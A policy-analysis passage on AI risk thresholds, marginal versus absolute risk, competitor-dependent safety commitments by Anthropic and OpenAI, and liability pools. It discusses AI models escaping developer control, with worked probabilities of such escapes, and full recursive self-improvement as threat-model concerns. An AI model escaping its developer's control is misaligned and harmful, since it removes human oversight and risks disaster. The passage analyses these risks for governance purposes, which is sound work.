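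Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more risk once it has a valuable model. It also leaves developers free to find better safeguards. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Somebody must also decide how much weight to give the model's benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.

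This is a sensible compromise for harms that society can recover from. For the worst outcomes, the IAEA's approach is safer, because a developer could meet a numerical limit through an error in its estimate.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) starts from outcomes that society should not tolerate. The report, from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds with a margin of safety but explicitly stops short of drawing red lines. It favours "good, not perfect" limits over waiting for better data. It asks developers to compare a model with an appropriate base case and judge whether the model adds a "minimal" or "substantial" risk.

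An early draft by Raman and colleagues covered only malicious uses. After consultations, they widened the scope to include discrimination and economic disruption, partly because a focus on dramatic future abilities can distract from harm that AI already does. That is a good reason to regulate those harms, but not all of them belong on a list for practical elimination. For example, if a company's model unfairly rejects people for jobs, a court can order the company to compensate them, and the company can correct the model. The list of outcomes to eliminate should be short enough for developers to meet a very demanding standard of proof for each one.

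### Whether the tail should decide everything

Economists have debated how much society should spend on extremely unlikely disasters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that the most extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. He listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers with comparable worst cases.

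Weitzman's argument combines a heavy tail with the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. Suppose its value is inversely proportional to the square of a person's income. If incomes fell to a tenth of today's, the dollar would be worth 100 times as much, and at a hundredth it would be worth 10,000 times as much. Now suppose the chances of these falls are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Each possibility then adds 1 to the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar (100 × 1/100 and 10,000 × 1/10,000). If this pattern continues without end for ever larger falls, the expected value is infinite, and people today should give up almost anything to provide that dollar.

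Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has. Limiting the worst possible loss makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on where the economist sets the limit, which cannot be determined from the data.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach ruin. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which is inconsistent with the second condition. In his own model, a climate catastrophe required very high warming, very high damage and governments failing to respond.

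Nordhaus is right that an infinite value cannot guide policy. Slowing AI could also cause extreme harm, for instance if a hostile government gained a decisive lead, and policymakers cannot weigh two losses against each other if both are infinite. But even a finite value can justify a lot of spending. If economists value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, cutting the chance of human extinction by 1 in a million is worth $80 billion.

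His point about governments responding is strong for climate change, which unfolds over decades, but much weaker for an AI disaster that leaves no time to respond. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore guide decisions about harms that people can correct, while practical elimination suits the few harms that are beyond correction.

### What competitors do

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

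Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds, given what other developers' models already make possible. It can be tiny for every developer even when the absolute risk is large. Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

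The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because a rival's dangerous model doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to escape. Suppose each of the five models independently has a 2 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one such disaster is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵), and it falls to 7.8 per cent if one company stops.

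Anthropic has set conditions for using this argument. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

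Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of these commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also includes a provision about competitors.

| Company | Situation | Evidence required | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
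| Anthropic | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Strong evidence | Delays as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI | A competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May reduce its own safeguards for that ability |

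OpenAI may make this reduction only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition offers little protection if the competitor is very careless. If the competitor's safeguards stopped only 10 per cent of attacks, OpenAI's could stop 11 per cent and still meet it.

OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place if it cannot confirm what a competitor has done, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply if it cannot establish what its competitors are doing. Those commitments also do not apply if one careless competitor is about to build a highly capable model, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. OpenAI's default for missing evidence is better, although Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause in any circumstances.

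These commitments may soon matter. Zinner reports that Anthropic based its November determination about automated research on expected future models. The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop".

Later that month, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it also delayed training. These decisions weaken the claim that no company can realistically slow down alone. But a company can easily reverse a voluntary pause, especially if a competitor releases a better model.

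In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can make it safe. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies. These laws would also slow frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. A law that binds every developer would largely answer the objection about competitors, at least within one country.

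Critics doubt that careful companies can make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters for marginal risk too, because a company that wrongly believes its own models are safe will think the world is safer if it stays in the race.

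### Who pays beyond the limit

Any accepted risk may lead to losses that somebody has to bear. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider compensation beyond that total, but victims have no guarantee of it.

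In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident, including compensation, clean-up and decommissioning, at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. The American pool would cover about 8 per cent of that. Supporters of the cap argue that without it nobody would have built reactors, and that the pool gives victims a reliable source of money. But the cap also gives operators less financial reason to prevent the largest accidents.

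Abolishing the cap would not solve the problem. Japanese law put no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company could not pay on that scale, so the government had to support it. AI developers, like any company, can pay only as much as their assets and insurance cover.

A shared pool could still improve AI developers' incentives. If every developer had to contribute after a competitor's accident, each would have a financial reason to care about the others' safeguards and object when one became careless. The pool would work best for harms such as large cyberattacks, where money can repair much of the damage. At $10 million per life, a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 would cost about $149 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. No pool could pay that, so the victims and their governments would bear almost all of the loss.
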